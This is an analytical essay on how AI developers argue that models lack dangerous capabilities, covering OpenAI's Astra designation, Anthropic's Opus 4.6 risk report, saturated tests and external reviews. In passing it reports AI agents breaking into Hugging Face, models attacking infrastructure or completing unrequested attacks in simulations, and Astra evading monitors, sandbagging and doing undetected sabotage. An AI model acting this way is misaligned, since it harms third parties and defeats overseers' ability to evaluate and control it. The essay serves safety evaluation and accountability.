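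OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other company, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. The expected-cost comparison gives some support to such a provision. If criminals can turn to a rival's unprotected model, a developer's own safeguards might prevent 20% of the loss in the example instead of 80%, and the break-even probability would rise from 10% to 40%. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and then none of them adds safeguards that would have been worthwhile if they had all added them.

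Version 3.4 is a weaker commitment than the 2025 policy, since an inconclusive test no longer requires Anthropic to take any particular action, but it is arguably a better way to assess risk. A Risk Report has to cover the model's behaviour and the safeguards as well as its capabilities, so it addresses P(H|C) directly. The misalignment threshold also includes a form of "cannot rule out", because a model reaches it when it is merely *plausible* that the model could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

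More careful wording has not removed the ambiguity. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. One version of the test is whether AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The company then had to decide whether it would count if progress stayed constant but would have slowed sharply without AI. It decided that it would not, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

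### How OpenAI handled Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. Critical is OpenAI's highest threshold. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It reached its conclusion about Astra the night before the announcement, after a few days of new test results and expert assessments.

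The framework gave OpenAI little guidance on what to do next. It specified no safeguards for the Critical level, and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified some. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but on 18 August the company said it was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

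OpenAI therefore drew up safeguards for Astra while still working on the model. It introduced isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Some training and evaluation continued under the new controls, while a significant number of other jobs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI could argue that this satisfied the framework, since it had specified safeguards and had not yet established that Astra was Critical. But outsiders had no published standard for Critical to check that claim against.

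OpenAI also applied the logic of "cannot rule out" to individual alarms. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A missed attack could spread to other companies' systems, which would be far worse than the computing time lost to an unnecessary pause.

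The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

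These successes are strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but they do not quite establish everything in the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI had to judge where the threshold lay by generalising from a browser, an operating system and a set of benchmarks. Its judgement was reasonable and erred on the side of caution.

The designation did not prevent a release. It obliged OpenAI to argue that safeguards made the risk acceptable, and the company had concluded by the same day that they did. Its argument covered both misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model:

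- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.
- Only a small group of testers would at first have access to its advanced cyber abilities.
- In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.
- Further monitors would watch Astra's reasoning and actions in use and stop activity that might be unauthorised.

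The refusal rate would not be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Safety therefore depends heavily on the classifiers and monitoring behind the refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the release began on 3 September, reported that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade the monitors. They still matter for later decisions, because any claim that a model like Astra lacks some other dangerous capability will depend on tests that such a model can deliberately fail without detection.

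The evidence about Astra's propensities also looked weaker by the end of the month. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", mainly because it stayed within its authorised scope, and it never misbehaved in OpenAI's simulations. But in simulations that AISI reported on 28 September, a pre-release version of Astra often completed unrequested attacks, and did so far more often than Sol. Astra's greater skill may explain part of the gap between the two models, and AISI's tests used different situations from OpenAI's. Still, results like these can undermine a release decision that rests on P(H|C).

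### Too early, too late, or the wrong trigger

Supporters of capability thresholds argue that they let developers act before anyone gets hurt. A kind of attack that has never happened has no record of harm to learn from, and OpenAI says such risks may need significant safeguards in advance. Thresholds also give developers' staff a reason to have the safeguards ready. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which it needed to comply with ASL-3. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but the classifiers exist, and other developers have built similar ones.

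One objection is that thresholds are based on capability, which is only one part of risk. The best evidence for this objection is the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had designated no model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The harm came from what the agents tended to do and from weak containment, and it happened during a test, before any question of release. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was then using for released models would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but was not using them in the test. Its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

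The framework did contain rules about misalignment, including safeguards for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity. The fault lay in where those rules applied, and a more accurate capability test would not have corrected it. OpenAI has since moved some precautions to an earlier stage. On 18 November it published safeguards for research, internal use and external release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place in environments without an internet connection. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

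Another objection is that thresholds trigger too late. If tests understate what a model can do, a rule triggered by test results will take effect after the model has already crossed the threshold. Developers can test more often or leave a margin, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. The first version of Anthropic's policy specified a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because frequent testing had left teams too little time to test thoroughly. A large jump in performance would still trigger an earlier assessment.

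Treating a capability as present when it can't be ruled out partly answers this objection, because the developer acts once its evidence of safety is no longer sufficient, without waiting for proof of danger. With Astra, this brought the first precautions forward by 25 days. The rule can't help when a test wrongly convinces evaluators that they have ruled the capability out. It also couldn't reduce the risk before 7 August, when OpenAI was already training and using Astra under weaker controls.

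Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, forecast in early 2025 that inability arguments would fail within a year. For help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, he was about right. In April 2025 OpenAI still wrote that, in the areas its framework tracked, its models were limited enough to be safe to release even without safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 the following month, and in June OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology. By February 2026 OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and Anthropic had said it could no longer make a strong argument that its models' biological risks were low.

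In biology, the inability argument failed because Anthropic could no longer prove that the capability was absent, although no one had proved that it was present. Inability arguments remain in use at higher thresholds and for other harms. Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk in August 2026 still depended on the claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities. Version 3.4 of its policy allows the first safety argument about sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations", with monitoring and evidence about propensity replacing them as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

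## Checking published claims that a model lacks a capability

When developers argue that a model lacks a capability, they mostly do so in periodic risk reports and in *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany new models. Outsiders usually can't rerun the tests, but they can check whether the published evidence supports the conclusion.

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, checked whether reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. He concluded that they mostly did not. Models often did well on the tests, and the companies did not explain why such results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the dangerous level. Google DeepMind shared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice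 tests without any human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even if it was stronger.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the previous version. METR had already obtained 0.51 with that previous version. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

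He thought companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, but that better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort.

### Six questions to ask

Readers can ask the following questions about any claim that a model lacks a capability. The order matters because careful testing doesn't help if the claim is about the wrong harm.

1. Which harm does the claim exclude? It should name an actor, a harm and a setting. "Does not help novices make known weapons" leaves out experts, new weapons and anything the model does on its own.
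2. Why does the harm require the capability? If a human colleague or another program could supply what the model lacks, the harm can happen anyway.
3. What result would have changed the conclusion? If no possible score would have done so, the test did not decide anything.
4. How did the testers elicit the model's performance? The report should describe the version of the model, its tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget.
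5. How much could the test have missed? This depends on the number of trials, on whether the test detects the capability in models known to have it, and on whether the model recognised the test.
6. How long does the claim hold? The report should give a date, or an event such as a new model or a better scaffold, after which someone has to check again.

If a report leaves a question unanswered, readers have less reason to change their initial estimate of how likely the model is to have the capability, but the gap is not evidence that the model has it. The developer may also have good evidence that it can't publish, especially in biology, where the details of a test can be dangerous.

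### Opus 4.6 and entry-level research

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considered the risks of a model that could automate research and development. Very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries or make other AI risks arrive sooner, and a model with dangerous goals could exploit the new technology. The report rated the risk of catastrophe from such automation as "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields and compared the model with an entry-level researcher at the company.

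| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | Support for the claim of inability |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | Solved about 21 on average | Some, though these are not research tasks |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the top score on most | Very little |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence with an entry-level researcher | None at that level |
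| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady for a year, in Anthropic's low-confidence estimate | Weak evidence against a sudden acceleration |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None" believed the model met the threshold | The main support |

Anthropic did state a threshold for the second set of tasks, and the model exceeded it, but Anthropic's conclusion stayed the same. This is defensible, because a low score on such a test can show that a model lacks an ability even if a high score wouldn't show that the model has it. But after that result, the test no longer supported the claim that the model lacked the ability, and the claim rested mostly on the survey.

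Survey respondents were asked whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Asking about future improvements was useful because it indicated roughly how long the claim would hold, but the answers were much less informative. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of this part of the Risk Report, based partly on unpublished material from Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

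One problem was that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they all would have chosen that answer. A unanimous "unlikely" could therefore mean any chance from zero to just under 50%. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

The result was also not unanimous at first, as five of the 16 gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Following up only with them could bias the result even if nobody felt pressured. If two people had misread the question in a way that made the model look too capable, and two others in a way that made it look too weak, Anthropic would have corrected only the first two. METR rated this a minor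 issue and saw no sign of strong pressure, although it received only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer the question directly.

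METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), assumes that Anthropic will correct its account of the missing answer, so it drops its criticism of that account. The correction would make the summary accurate but would not make the survey much stronger, and METR reaches the same overall verdict in both versions.

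The updated review also says that the survey's title referred to the threshold that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and that the table with the main question was about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could lead staff to understate the model's abilities. It also doubted, based on its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that they can judge the best performance anyone could elicit from a model they have hardly used. Some of the staff's experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

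METR's objection about necessity would remain even if the survey were perfect. Research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic's recommended threshold, quoted in the same Risk Report, covers models that "dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams as well as models that automate it. Showing that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher does not rule out such an acceleration.

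Staff said, for example, that the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. A human manager could oversee the tasks and set the priorities. The same staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR's doubts about surveys also apply to these estimates, but the estimates are more relevant to acceleration than the question about replacement is.

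Later wording covers more of the gap. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic claimed both that the model was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and that it did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. This evidence included METR's own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. The absence of harm is usually weak evidence that a capability is absent. It is stronger here because many researchers had access to the model, wanted to automate their work and had good reason to announce any success. But nobody had this evidence in February, so Anthropic's claim was poorly supported when the company made it, though it was probably true.

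### When tests saturate

A test is *saturated* when models do so well on it that it no longer shows what they can't do. Anthropic conceded in its Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in the AI newsletter The Memo (*Special edition*, 2026), that most of its automated tests of AI research were saturated and "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold.

The same thing has happened in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the model highly capable on all of the organisation's biology benchmarks. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed another pre-release model and reported that it outscored every human expert on *static* tests, which measure knowledge. Its results were also strong, but less conclusive, on tasks that it had to do on a computer, such as designing proteins with specialised software.

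When a model saturates a benchmark, its developer loses the best evidence for an inability argument, which is failure at easier versions of the dangerous task. The developer then has to rely on expert opinion and on limitations people have noticed while using the model. Saturation does not establish that the model is dangerous, however, as the gap between test scores and laboratory results in Hong and colleagues' trial showed.

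An expert's impression that a model lacks a capability is harder to check than a failed task. Evaluators can repeat the task with a different scaffold, count the attempts, and try it on a model known to have the ability. A limitation the expert observed may also come from the set-up rather than the model. For example, a model that loses track of a long project might manage it with a scaffold that keeps notes.

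The assessor's starting estimate has usually risen too, because the model has just passed everything else. Suppose, with invented figures, that P(C) is now 60% and experts then judge the model incapable. If they would reach that verdict on 40% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones, P(C) falls only to 40%. A failure on a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 would have lowered it to 13%.

Developers can write harder tests, but a realistic test may be out of date by the time it finishes, as the laboratory trials were. Anthropic expected judgements like the one in its survey to become substantially more ambiguous. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliably correct answers for Opus 5.

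### Known weapons and novel ones

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help people with basic training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

The system card for a related model, Mythos 5.1, shows most clearly the weakness that keeps a model below CB-2. Anthropic considers rare expert talent to be the limiting factor in developing novel weapons, and judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could not functionally replace it. If that is right, a team without the necessary experts cannot complete such a weapon with the model's help, so the argument for necessity is fairly good for that team.

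The finding about CB-2 is weaker evidence against harm from a team that already has experts. If a project needs three rare specialists, a team with two of them needs a model that can replace the third, but a team with all three could use a less capable model to finish in half the time. The finding does not rule out this speedup.

Anthropic's definition used to be closer to the second case. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the threshold originally described help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. In what Anthropic called a clarification, version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

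The change matters because Anthropic's findings have changed too. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not give uplift to well-resourced actors trying to produce novel weapons. In its later system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though that sentence does not specify novel weapons. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Someone who remembers the old description could easily take "not CB-2" to mean that the model gives expert teams little help, which is no longer what it means.

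Whether better elicitation could remove the weakness depends on what the model lacks. Specialists contribute knowledge, skill with design software, the ability to plan over months, and a sense of which untried ideas will work. Search tools could supply much of the knowledge, and a scaffold could run the software and keep track of a plan. A sense of what will work comes partly from experiments, so better prompts probably won't produce it. Fine-tuning on laboratory results or working with someone who can run experiments might. A finding that a model plans poorly therefore needs much more evidence about elicitation than a finding that it lacks unpublished data.

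An independent review by MCNAIR notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic's most recent automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Tests involving people can measure more directly whether a model replaces an expert. But they are slow to repeat with a different scaffold or a new model, so under-elicitation is more likely to go unnoticed.

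The finding also needs to be renewed often. Anthropic reached it for Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within about four months. It was already much less sure about Mythos 5 than it had been before, so each later finding should rest on new evidence, not just the conclusion about the previous model. Safeguards make a mistaken finding less dangerous. For example, Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, which lowers P(H|C) if the model turns out to be more capable than the tests indicated.

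### Threat ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. One of the card's negative findings was that Astra is weak at coming up with new biological threats.

Turner (2026) quotes the passage in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive, non-public information about existing and novel threats from a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without its usual restrictions. The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that Astra "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

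This excludes only a narrow harm, in which a person with little knowledge asks the model for an idea and gets a good one. It does not exclude help with known agents, for which OpenAI rated the model High. A novel weapon requires an idea, but an expert could supply it and use Astra for the work that follows.

The minimal prompts suit the adversary OpenAI had in mind, but they show much less about what a skilled team could get from the model with worked examples, literature searches and many attempts. OpenAI's exploratory EUREKA-Bench could help show why the model did poorly, because it grades the novelty of the methods a model invents for problems in computational biology. If Astra scored high for novelty on that benchmark and still produced poor threat ideas, the prompts or the model's reluctance would be a more likely explanation than a lack of creativity.

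Readers can't easily tell how much the exercise could have missed. It relied on the judgement of two people, and OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason, but it means readers can't count the attempts or check the verdict. The exercise was a pilot, and the passage gives no standard for strong performance. The same problem affected another test, in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project Astra could carry out alone. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift.

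Sandbagging is another possibility. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in Astra than in its predecessor. Astra's scores fell slightly on the biology tests for the High level and rose slightly overall on those for the Critical level. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists and reports record scores on two scientific benchmarks. A model that gets better at science but worse at dangerous biology fits the pattern Clymer recommends looking for. This is weak evidence of sandbagging, since a slight fall could be noise or a side effect of training. Mowshowitz's worry also came more from a general concern about sandbagging than from these scores.

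The system card contains a more concrete negative finding about hacking. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model managed to attack a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Even if those challenges were a random sample of protected targets, the formula for a run of failures would only limit the success rate to 18%. Two weeks later, AISI reported that Astra had succeeded on Zero Energy. This does not contradict Irregular's finding, because the targets were different, but a reader who had concluded from that finding that Astra could not attack well-defended systems would have been wrong. OpenAI did not draw that conclusion, and rated both models Critical.

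Findings like these go out of date quickly as new models are released. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that none of the models it covered reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The first users got access to GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Less than five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached the threshold, although GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

### Which of the 2025 complaints the new reports answer

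The 2026 reports explain their reasoning better than those Stein-Perlman criticised. In February, Anthropic set out each piece of evidence, disclosed that Opus 4.6 had exceeded a rule-out score, and listed the weaknesses it thought still mattered. Stein-Perlman had complained that readers could not tell which tests Anthropic's conclusions depended on. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 separates the evaluations used to assess High and Critical biological capabilities from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which tests OpenAI meant to rely on.

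The companies have said less about what would change their minds. Opus 4.6 exceeded a stated score without changing the conclusion, and the test of simulated laboratory work had no threshold. Outsiders can also check little against a definition such as "functionally replacing rare expert talent" unless the developer describes what a model would have to do to meet it. OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity is easier to check because it describes attacks that testers can try to reproduce.

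Anthropic tests for dangerous biology capabilities with a helpful-only model, and OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. These steps address one elicitation problem, refusals, but they don't show that the testers used the best scaffold or allowed enough attempts. Readers often still have to trust the developer about that.

METR's external review of Anthropic's February report is the clearest progress on accountability. METR saw unpublished evidence, found that Anthropic had miscounted an answer, and published its disagreement. Anthropic made no redactions and did not block publication, but it had the power to do so, and METR wants to remove that veto from future reviews. External review is also not yet routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested one for the August Risk Report but, according to thezvi,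 had not.
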